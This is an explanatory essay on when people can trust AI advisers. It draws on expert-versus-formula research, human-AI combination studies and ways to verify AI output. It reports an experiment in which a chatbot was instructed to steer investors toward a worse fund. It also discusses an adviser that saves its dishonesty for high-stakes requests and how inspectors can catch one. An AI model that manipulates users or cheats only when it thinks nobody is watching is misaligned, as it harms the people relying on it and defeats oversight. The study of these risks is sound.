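In one published exception, Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers got 74 per cent right on average, and models of their judgments got 72 per cent. Goldberg reanalysed the data after correcting for some highly skewed financial ratios, and 72 per cent of the models then beat the officers they were based on. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 80 per cent right, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better. But he found this after the outcomes were known, and someone choosing a ratio in advance might have picked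 a worse one.

### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the standard argument for letting experts overrule a formula, which is that they may know a relevant fact that the formula omits. Suppose a table that doesn't account for broken legs gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. If he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero.

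Whether experts should be allowed to overrule a formula depends on how many of the exceptions they see are real. Suppose a formula is right in 750 of 1,000 cases. Of the cases it gets wrong, 20 have something unusual about them that an expert could notice, and she notices 15. Letting her overrule the formula in those 15 raises the total to 765. But suppose she also overrules it in 100 ordinary cases that she mistakenly thinks are special. The formula was right in about 77 of those and wrong in 23, so she loses a net total of about 53 correct answers, and the total drops to 712. With 15 real exceptions, she would do more harm than good if she also acted on more than about 28 imaginary ones.

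The evidence suggests that experts go well past that limit. The 1989 review in *Science* describes a study of people with possible progressive brain damage, in which a formula identified 83 per cent of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians got 58 per cent right by themselves and 75 per cent when they also saw the formula's answer. Less experienced clinicians went from 63 to 68 per cent. The formula helped both groups, but both would have done better by copying it. The review concludes that clinicians find too many exceptions and might do better if they overruled formulas less often, though nobody had tested this properly.

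People also judge a formula's mistakes more harshly than their own. Dawes knew of a veterans' hospital that adopted Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis, then dropped it because it made obvious errors, even though no clinician had ever outperformed it. A fair comparison would have included the clinicians' errors too.

Meehl thought experts should keep looking for the unusual, but that someone should record how often they are right. Overruling a formula is itself a prediction, so after a few dozen overrides the hospital can check whether they helped. It can also restrict overrides to exceptions that anyone would recognise, such as the professor's broken leg, and rule out those based on a feeling that a patient is different.

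### What the critics say

Some of the famous comparisons are weaker than their reputation. The judges who predicted grades in Dawes's table were graduate students, so those rows are little evidence about experts. The admissions committee in the last row were experts, but the comparison covers only 23 students because the committee kept changing its rating scale. With so few students, a correlation of 0.19 could easily have come out 0.2 higher or lower. The committee had also admitted all of these students, so they differed less on the qualities it had selected for, which makes its judgment look worse than it was. The larger syntheses matter more because their results don't depend on any one study.

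A different complaint is that overall accuracy treats all mistakes alike. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* found that differences between doctors and diagnostic formulas probably came from how much evidence each required before calling a patient ill. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A doctor catches 95 of them, raises 200 false alarms, and is right about 795 patients overall. A formula catches 80, raises 90 false alarms, and is right about 890. If a missed case does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the doctor's mistakes do as much harm as 250 false alarms and the formula's as much as 290, so the doctor is the better choice despite being less accurate. That changes if a missed case is less than about seven times as harmful as a false alarm, when the formula does less harm.

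Although this is a good reason to distrust a simple percentage, it is a weak argument against formulas, because a hospital can lower the formula's threshold to catch more cases and then compare it with the doctor again.

*Clinical judgement in violence risk assessment* argues that the studies measure the wrong skill, because clinicians learn to manage danger rather than forecast it. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help. They are right, but the objection still applies to some of the data. If a psychiatrist judges a patient dangerous and the patient hurts nobody because the treatment worked, the study records the judgement as a false alarm.

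The studies also cover only questions for which somebody had a formula and could learn the answer fairly soon. Dawes admits that outcomes such as first-year grades are "short-term and unprofound". He sees no reason why experts should do relatively better over longer periods, and notes that critics had 25 years to produce an example. But researchers can't easily compare experts with formulas on a question like whether to change careers, and the lack of such studies shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

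### Where an AI adviser belongs

A trained AI model can count as a formula, so Meehl's work alone doesn't justify ignoring AI advice. Recht classes machine learning as actuarial prediction because it turns rates in past data into forecasts, and Grove included early AI programs among mechanical methods. If a bank trains a model on its past loans and the model does well on new ones, the older research is a reason to follow the model when a loan officer disagrees.

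A chatbot is harder to classify as an expert or a formula. Like a clinician, it accepts any facts in any order, and nobody can write down the weights it gives them. But a reworded prompt or an added gender label can change its advice, whereas a regression on income and savings would always give the same answer for the same inputs.

Some of this inconsistency is easy to remove. Suppose that a chatbot, like the loan officer, has a method that is right 80 per cent of the time but departs from it at random in one answer out of ten. A saver who asks a yes-or-no question three times, in separate conversations, and takes the majority answer will get the chatbot's usual answer about 97 per cent of the time, which raises accuracy from 74 to about 78 per cent. Repetition doesn't help with the gender label, which would push all three answers the same way.

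A chatbot can, however, allow for a "broken leg", an unusual fact that a formula leaves out, such as an illness or inheritance that a saver tells it about. Meehl wrote that the statistical methods of his day could not detect such exceptions, and that detecting them was the main thing experts could still offer. Recht adds that language models can now read whole medical records, so predictions can use far more of what a doctor sees. But a chatbot can also identify exceptions mistakenly, and experience with human experts suggests measuring whether most of the exceptions it finds are real.

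### Complex models against simple ones

If a few equally weighted facts predict so well, a much more complex model may add little. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge, which reported its results in 2020. Its organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 facts about each of some 4,200 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. About 160 teams entered, many using machine learning. The best entries explained around 20 per cent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and around 5 per cent in the other outcomes. They were only slightly better than a regression on four facts that researchers had picked.

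Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 cases per fact helps to explain this. The teams could fit their models to about half of the families, which is enough for 100 to 140 facts, so most of the 13,000 facts could only add noise. Much of what happens to a family in six years may also be luck, or depend on things nobody recorded.

The first limit applies less to a language model, because it can draw on information from outside the dataset. Its training text includes the fact that unpaid bills often come before an eviction, so it doesn't need data on a thousand families to find that pattern, much as Dawes's judges already knew that good grades are a good sign. Today's models are also far more capable than anything the teams had in 2020, but the second limit applies to every model, however capable. Both limits matter for share prices, which may be one reason why language models' trading strategies did worse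 in longer tests.

Complex models easily outperform simple rules when data are plentiful and mostly determine the answer. A formula that adds up a few equally weighted facts cannot play chess or recognise a face. The saver should therefore ask how predictable the thing she wants to know is. An AI adviser can improve much more on a simple rule when it interprets a tax code than when it forecasts next year's share prices.

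### How far the older evidence reaches

Research on experts and formulas gives good grounds for ignoring an adviser when a formula already has a track record on similar cases and the adviser is only offering another way to combine the same facts. This applies to a parole board with a tested scale, whether the adviser who disagrees with the scale is a psychiatrist or a chatbot.

Studies in which formulas beat experts compare their predictions, but a saver's index fund makes no predictions to compare. For many other questions people bring to a chatbot, such as how to arrange their affairs after a divorce, no tested formula exists, and Grove and Meehl concede that nobody can use a formula they don't have. The alternative to the AI's judgement is then the person's own, and the studies don't show which of those is better.

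An organisation that makes many similar decisions can test for itself whether an AI's advice is better than a simple rule. Grove and Meehl point out that testing someone else's formula takes little more than a clerk to tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. A pension scheme could compare an AI adviser with its current rule in the same way, and for yes-or-no questions it need only look at the cases where the two disagree. If they disagree in 60 cases out of 300 and the AI is right in 40 of those, the result is unlikely to be luck, because two equally good methods would produce a split at least that favourable to the AI less than once in a hundred times.

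Someone who makes too few decisions to tally can still divide the work as Dawes suggests. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new bullet, and supporters and opponents each backed their own ballistics experts. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, and had the experts rate each bullet only on those points, such as stopping power and the risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on which point mattered most, so the psychologists weighted them equally. The winning bullet stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council accepted it. A saver comparing pension plans could likewise choose the points she cares about, have an AI adviser rate each plan on them, and add up the ratings herself. She could then check any rating, such as the one for fees, against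 the plan's documents.

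## Whether people can tell good AI advice from bad

To follow an AI adviser when it is right and keep to her own judgement when it is wrong, a saver has to be able to tell which advice is right, in a subject the adviser knows better than she does. Most people who use AI advice probably think they are following it selectively in this way. But even the trained clinicians who overruled formulas treated too many cases as exceptions.

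### Hits and false alarms

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measure this ability with two rates. Both concern cases where a person has answered a yes-or-no question and the AI disagrees with her. The hit rate, H, is how often she switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often she switches when the AI is wrong. If she is right with probability u by herself, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

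accuracy = ua + u(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − u)aH.

The first term covers cases where she and the AI are both right, and Berger and colleagues assume that she keeps her answer. In the second, she is right and rejects the AI's wrong answer. In the third, she is wrong and accepts the AI's correction.

Suppose the saver is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, H is 0.6 and F is 0.3. Her accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.144 = 0.802. Weighing the advice makes her only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than if she had copied the AI every time. If F is 0.5 instead, her accuracy falls to 0.774, and she would do better to copy the AI every time.

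She and the AI disagree in 38 cases out of 100. The AI is right in 24 of those and wrong in the other 14. To do better than copying the AI, she must reject wrong advice at more than 24/14, or about 1.7, times the rate at which she rejects right advice. In the first case she rejects 70 per cent of the wrong advice and 40 per cent of the right advice, a ratio of 1.75, which is barely enough.

A better adviser makes this harder. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, she must reject wrong advice more than eight times as often as right advice. With the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, she would be right 86 per cent of the time, 9 points worse than if she had copied the AI.

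Her general readiness to take advice matters too. Berger and colleagues separate it from discrimination, her ability to tell right advice from wrong, with a standard measure from psychology:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the first case d′ is about 0.78. Someone with the same d′ who accepted advice more readily could follow 86 per cent of the right advice and 62 per cent of the wrong advice, and she would be right 82 per cent of the time. So a person who knows that an adviser is usually more accurate than she is can gain by giving way more often, without getting any better at spotting its mistakes.

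### Keeping the judgements separate

Berger and colleagues examined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, whose tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI systems were right 77 per cent of the time. When an AI disagreed with them, people mostly stuck to what they already thought. They switched to the AI's answer in only 34 per cent of cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80 per cent of cases where it was wrong.

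The researchers propose having a person and an AI answer separately, so that nobody has to judge the AI's advice. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. With the saver's figures, and a second person who is also right 70 per cent of the time, accuracy rises to 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826.

Berger and colleagues tested this by pairing answers that people had given without AI advice. The method beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It also won 11 of 16 comparisons with AI systems that explained their answers. It lost three, all from a study of fake hotel reviews in which people were right only 51 per cent of the time. The AI in that study was right 87 per cent of the time, but the formula gives an accuracy of only about 70 per cent when someone who is nearly guessing settles every disagreement.

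The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it uses two people instead of one. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Organisations can limit the extra work by giving the second role to their best judges, who see only the disputed cases. The least accurate people did 17 points better when paired with a top performer than when they received AI advice.

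Copying the AI would have done about as well as relying on the second person. In 100 typical cases, people and AI disagreed in about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those. People who received advice were right in about 17 or 18 of the 34, and the second person was right in about 21. On these averages, separate judgements make up for people's mistakes about which AI answers to follow, but add little to the AI's own accuracy. An organisation may still want separate judgements because the law requires a person to decide, or because it doesn't yet know how accurate its AI is.

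A saver can use a version of this herself by writing down her answer before she asks the chatbot. If the two answers differ, she can ask somebody who has seen neither. A second conversation with the same model isn't an independent check, since it would probably repeat any mistake the first one made.

### People and AI together

Other experiments had similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score 2.3 points below whichever of the two was better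 alone.

The losses came from tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination showed a gain (g = 0.19), though with only 34 results this could have been chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was too large to be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

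Who was better to begin with mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. If their errors on birds were independent, at least one of them was right 95 per cent of the time, so people must have settled most disagreements correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, people are worst at judging which advice to follow in the subjects where they most need it.

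The same researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the results, and it updates itself as new studies appear. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results because most studies didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

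Both analyses set a demanding standard because they compare the combination of person and AI with whichever was better alone, which an experimenter learns only after scoring them. A saver who doesn't know whether she or the chatbot is better at a task can't choose the better one, but combining the two at least keeps her from relying entirely on the worse one.

The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and finds that most of the studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. People working with AI tended to do better than either people or AI alone when they got both feedback and explanations from the AI, but worse than the better of the two when they got explanations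 without feedback. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people need to see results to learn which explanations to trust. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from comparing different studies. If the pattern holds, a saver can learn to judge a chatbot's answers about fund fees, because she can check them the same day, but can hardly learn to judge its advice on what to own for thirty years.

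### Two funds and a chatbot

In most of these experiments the AI was meant to give correct advice, but *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested a chatbot instructed to promote the worse of two investments.

Each investor received 100 units of money in each of six periods and first decided how much of it, x, to put into an index fund every period. Then she chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9 per cent of the final value. Provider B took 6 units and 3 per cent. What she ends up with is therefore proportional to

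(x − 2) × 0.91 with A, and (x − 6) × 0.97 with B.

If x is 50, A comes to 43.7 and B to 42.7, so A is better. If x is 100, A comes to 89.2 and B to 91.2, so B is better. The switch happens at about 67 units. The index multiplies both amounts equally, so neither market movements nor an investor's attitude to risk affects which provider is better.

Among investors who received no advice, 63.7 per cent chose the better of two providers. Investors in the other groups could exchange up to ten messages with an adviser that promoted one of the providers at random. Some talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Others talked to the same chatbot but were told that it came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on the investor's choice. The rest talked to a person who earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the promoted provider.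 The table shows how many chose the better provider.

| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Layperson on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot was able to identify the better provider. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, 1,000 times with randomly drawn amounts, it answered correctly 99 per cent of the time.

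If nobody moved away from the provider that the chatbot promoted, these results imply a hit rate of about 65 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 46 per cent. They also imply that the chatbot had to promote the better provider at least 55 per cent of the time for investors to choose as well, on average, as they did with no advice. An adviser that chose which provider to promote by coin toss would have left them slightly worse off than with no advice.

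Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. However, investors knew only that the bank stood to gain from one of the choices, not which one or how much. A warning that the bank earned more from Provider A might have worked better.

The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than laypeople paid on commission. The comparison with professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional, and the difference could have been due to chance when both promoted the worse provider. GPT-5 mini rated the transcripts for persuasiveness without being told who the adviser was. On average, it gave the chatbot 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. These scores statistically account for most of the chatbot's advantage, though a model may give higher ratings to arguments written in its own style. Few investors questioned their adviser much, and most often they sent a single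 message.

Knowing more didn't protect people from bad advice. Investors who put at least 67 units into the fund tended to have higher financial literacy, and 87.7 per cent of them chose correctly without advice, but only 48 per cent did when the chatbot promoted the worse provider. Some of the correct choices may have come from just picking the lower percentage fee, because Provider B charged that fee and was the better choice for this group. Investors who put in less gained most from honest advice. Without advice, 28 per cent of them chose correctly, compared with between 74 and 86 per cent with honest advice from the chatbots.

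Investors had little reason to check the chatbot's argument, because the worse provider cost someone who put everything into the fund only about 6 pence on average. People choosing a real pension might check more carefully, but they would also have more than two fees to compare, and a difference of 2 per cent would be just as easy to overlook.

Investors were slightly less satisfied with the chatbot when it promoted the worse provider, rating it 3.75 out of 5 instead of 4.08, so they noticed something, but not enough to act on it. They would have done much better by dividing the fixed fee by the amount invested and adding the percentage fee, a calculation Greubel and colleagues mention in a footnote. For someone investing 50 units, A costs 4 + 9 = 13 per cent and B costs 12 + 3 = 15 per cent. In this experiment, the provider with the lower total is always the better one, so investors who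 used this calculation would not have needed to judge how convincing the chatbot was.

### Asking for the answer one wants

An honest chatbot can still mislead someone who wants a particular answer. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues gave 374 people real incentives to invest well. Some could use a search engine, some could use a chatbot, and some had no extra source of information. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it, which is usually good for long-term savers. They also seemed to find investing easier and feel more confident in their choices.

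The researchers had also led participants to hold certain beliefs. Those who used the chatbot could get it to confirm those beliefs, and came to hold them more strongly, even though the chatbot had no bias. In the formula, u is the saver's accuracy before she hears the AI's answer. If her questions lead the AI to repeat her own view, its agreement is no evidence that she is right, and she misses disagreements that could have corrected her. She can avoid some of this by asking which of two funds is cheaper instead of asking why her favourite is a good choice.

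Evidence from actual trading is more encouraging. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1.7 million questions about shares that people had put to a large Chinese AI platform, so their findings don't depend on an artificial task. Users gave better feedback on answers with more accurate trading signals, and were more likely to keep using the service after receiving them. They may have recognised good answers when they read them, or they may have waited a few days to see what the share price did. The second would be learning from results, which fits the re-analysis of the experiments.

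### What a layperson can go by

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who knows little about a subject can choose between two experts who disagree. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, signs of self-interest or bias, and track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, and an AI can imitate some of this evidence more easily than the rest.

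A layperson usually can't judge experts' arguments directly, because they depend on claims she can't check. But Goldman thinks she can learn something from how the experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He was wary of quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. A language model can rebut almost anything, so she can now learn little from whether it replies or how smoothly.

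Agreement among experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. What a second adviser's agreement adds is the ratio

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong).

Suppose an idea is as likely to be sound as not, and the first adviser recommends sound ideas three times as often as unsound ones. His recommendation raises the chance that the idea is sound to 75 per cent. A follower who always agrees with him is as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right, a ratio of 1, so the follower's agreement leaves the chance at 75 per cent. A second adviser who agrees 95 per cent of the time when the first is right and 60 per cent when he is wrong has a ratio of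 about 1.6, and his agreement raises the chance to 83 per cent. Copies of one AI model are close to Goldman's followers. Models from different companies may be more independent, but they learn from much of the same text.

An adviser may also anticipate the second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what his client's chatbot will recommend. Suppose he wants the client to put 60 per cent of her money into his fund, knows that the chatbot will suggest 20 per cent, and expects her to take the average. He recommends 100 per cent to bring the average to 60. This works perfectly only if he knows whether she will consult the chatbot. If he is unsure, no single recommendation gets him what he wants in both cases, so she is better off not telling him.

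Credentials are harder to fake, as long as the saver checks them with the issuer, because a chatbot that claims to be a licensed adviser can't add itself to the regulator's register.

People can also judge an adviser's interests from evidence that the adviser doesn't control. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Someone who knew nothing about the drugs could still have treated drug-company funding as a warning. A saver can similarly find out who pays for a chatbot and whether that company sells investment funds. The experiment with the two providers suggests that people make little use of such information even when they have it, so she might do better to set a rule beforehand, such as never buying a fund from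 the company that supplies the advice.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson can't predict an eclipse, but she can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. An adviser can't easily explain away a wrong prediction that somebody wrote down at the time, but it can still mislead people by choosing which predictions they see. Suppose a company sends 1,024 savers a forecast for next month's market, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. Each month it drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest in the same way. After ten months, one saver has seen ten correct forecasts in a row. This is easy to do with a chatbot that writes to each user privately, so a record is useful only if it includes what the adviser told everyone.

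*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute themselves, but doubts that judging the experts' reliability will dependably lead them to a better-justified view. For AI advisers, that pessimism seems right about any evidence the saver gets from the conversation itself, but excessive about evidence from public registers and complete records.

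### Admitting ignorance

People often trust an adviser more after hearing "I don't know". Skipper (2020), in *The Humility Heuristic*, defends this habit with probability theory. If an adviser asserts p, and has also admitted to not knowing some other thing q, the assertion is slightly better evidence than it would otherwise be:

P(p | asserts p and admits ignorance of q) > P(p | asserts p).

The main condition is that advisers who admit ignorance are less likely to assert p when p is false. Skipper also has to exclude some odd cases. For example, someone who names the capital of France but admits to not knowing the capital of Italy may just be confused. When the admission has no bearing on whether p is true or on whether the adviser will assert it, the main condition alone determines whether the admission is a reason to trust the adviser about p.

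Suppose half of all advisers are careful and recommend 10 per cent of unsound ideas, while the other half are careless and recommend 70 per cent. Both recommend 80 per cent of sound ideas, and half of all ideas are sound. A recommendation from an unknown adviser is then sound 67 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of careful advisers and 20 per cent of careless ones sometimes admit ignorance, a recommendation from an adviser who has done so is sound 78 per cent of the time. But if careless advisers learn to admit ignorance as often as careful ones, the figure falls back to 67 per cent, because the admission no longer helps people tell the two apart.

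A company could train its chatbot to admit ignorance about unimportant things without losing sales. The saver can set a harder test by asking about a fund she has made up. If the chatbot describes the fund's history, it is inventing things, and she has reason to doubt its other answers. If it replies that it can't find the fund, it has shown that it can sometimes recognise the limits of its knowledge, which a humble manner alone doesn't show. The test doesn't reveal motives, though, so a chatbot could pass it and still recommend whichever real fund pays its owner most.

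## How far AI advice can be checked now

The saver can check the advice itself instead of judging the adviser. The work this takes depends on the claim, and a single recommendation may mix claims she can check in a minute with others that nobody will ever settle. Suppose a chatbot recommends that she sell her index fund and buy one that holds smaller companies.

| The chatbot's claim | How to check it | What the check takes |
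|---|---|---|
| The new fund charges 0.10 per cent a year | Read the fund's official documents | A few minutes |
| Selling the old fund will add $1,200 to her tax bill | Redo the sum from her records and the tax rules | An evening, or an accountant's fee |
| Smaller companies will do better next year | Wait, then repeat with many similar forecasts | A year for each result |
| The change suits her plans for retirement | Live through retirement | Decades, and she never sees how the alternative would have gone |

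If the first two claims are correct, she has learned that the chatbot can read documents and do sums. She knows little more than before about the last two, which the recommendation depends on.

### Proofs

Some work is extremely hard to do but easy to check, because a computer can check it. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that had supported much of computer science for almost thirty years. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains the hypothesis with a puzzle about a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each. A setting of the switches satisfies a rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether any setting satisfies every rule.

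If an adviser supplies a setting, anyone can check it by going down the list. If the adviser reports that no setting works, checking is much harder, because n switches have 2ⁿ settings. With 300 switches, there are more settings than atoms in the observable universe. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed number δ above zero, every method would need at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest puzzles. OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than δn.

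OpenAI verified the result in Lean, a programming language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, and people don't need access to the adviser to check its proof. For example, Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026, 10,000 AI agents running on an OpenAI model that the public can't use found that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that they sometimes give a fluid infinite speed. Lean has checked that proof too, and Scientific American describes this check as all but guaranteeing that the proof is correct.

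Someone still has to make sure that the computer checked the right statement. Szeider did this for the switches result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The formal statement correctly expressed what OpenAI intended, and although its bound was weaker than the one in the paper's main theorem, it was enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider also found that the new method saves no effort on puzzles with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules, a number almost 40,000 digits long, because it tries all the settings. Advice to plan deliveries with this method would therefore be useless to a haulage company, even with a flawless proof.

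Understanding the proof took more work than verifying it. OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort, and he recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo said the first version was completely unreadable, so the team wrote a clearer one before publication.

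The saver's questions seldom have answers that can be proved, but she can ask for answers that are easier to check than to produce. If she wants to clear three loans with $900 a month, the chatbot can give her a month-by-month schedule. She can use a spreadsheet to check that the payments never exceed $900 a month and that the balances reach zero. This won't show whether another schedule would cost less interest. As with the switches, it is harder to check that a solution is the best one than to check that it works.

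### Track records

Other advice proves right or wrong within weeks, so an adviser can build up a record. For forecasts that give probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is q and the adviser states p, its average score is

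q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the stated probability, and it is smallest when p equals q, so an adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. If a kind of event happens 70 per cent of the time, an adviser that always states 70 per cent scores 0.21 on average, while one that always states 90 per cent scores 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and always answers 50 per cent.

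A short record is weak evidence of an adviser's skill. An adviser that answers 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly needs around 150 questions to have a four-in-five chance of doing significantly better than a coin toss at the usual 5 per cent level. If the questions are all about the same few months of interest rates, it needs more, because one surprise would affect many of the answers.

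An AI can answer 150 questions about past events in minutes, and researchers can score it without waiting for outcomes. But, as with tests on old share prices, the answers may already be in the model's training text. Suppose a fifth of them are, and the model reproduces those and gets 60 per cent of the rest right. It will score 68 per cent instead of 60. Researchers can look for this problem by comparing the model's scores on events from before and after its training text ends, or avoid it by asking only about things that nobody has published.

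Records are also least informative where mistakes do the most harm. If advice gains the saver 1 when it is sound and loses her 500 when it isn't, break-even trust is 500/501, or about 99.8 per cent, even if the advice is free. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an adviser is that reliable, she would need to see about 1,500 sound recommendations in a row, all on decisions like hers rather than everyday budgeting questions.

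A record also can't expose an adviser that is saving its dishonesty for higher stakes, but a regulator can look for one by mixing test cases into real requests. Suppose that one in twenty of the people who ask a chatbot where to move a whole pension are inspectors who already know the right answer. If the chatbot can't tell them apart from customers and cheats everyone who asks, the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching it within the first 60 requests. An individual saver can't run this test, because she has only one pension to ask about.

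### Questions without an answer key

It may never be clear whether advice on strategy or policy was good. A ministry that follows an AI's plan for regulating banks will see what happens next, but not what would have happened under another plan.

AI models also seem to be weaker at this kind of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This fits Christiano's point that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. If they are right, an AI adviser's brilliance at mathematics gives a ministry little evidence that the adviser's plan for the banks is sound.

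In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' own authors graded the results as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the budget unspent. Owen and Bye (2026) report a similar result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen, and the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gains.

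Kapoor and Narayanan worked on both the essay and the experiment, so the two aren't independent. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents ran mainly on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and developers have released stronger models since. Even if those models do much better, checking their work this way will take just as long. The graders had already spent months on the same questions and still needed days for each review, which is why the experiment covered only two papers.

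Ordinary peer review needs less time, but its verdicts are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers and announcing only the ones that are accepted. If a worthless paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer that submits twenty has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

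Another AI might be able to do the checking. In the experiment, AI reviewers never accepted the agents' drafts in dozens of rounds, and they spotted many of the faults that the human graders found later. This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can recognise poor work that it can't yet improve. But a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have accepted none of these drafts, so someone would have to test the reviewers on good papers too, to see whether they can tell the difference.

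*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) made expert judgement easier to apply by collecting it in advance. Scientists at American national laboratories each proposed a follow-up to a published paper and listed the conditions that any acceptable version had to meet. Nine AI agents then wrote 15 follow-ups each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Before the ministry asks for a plan, it could likewise write down what any acceptable plan must state, such as its estimated cost and what result within the first year would show that it was failing. That last condition turns part of an open-ended judgement into a forecast that somebody can score.

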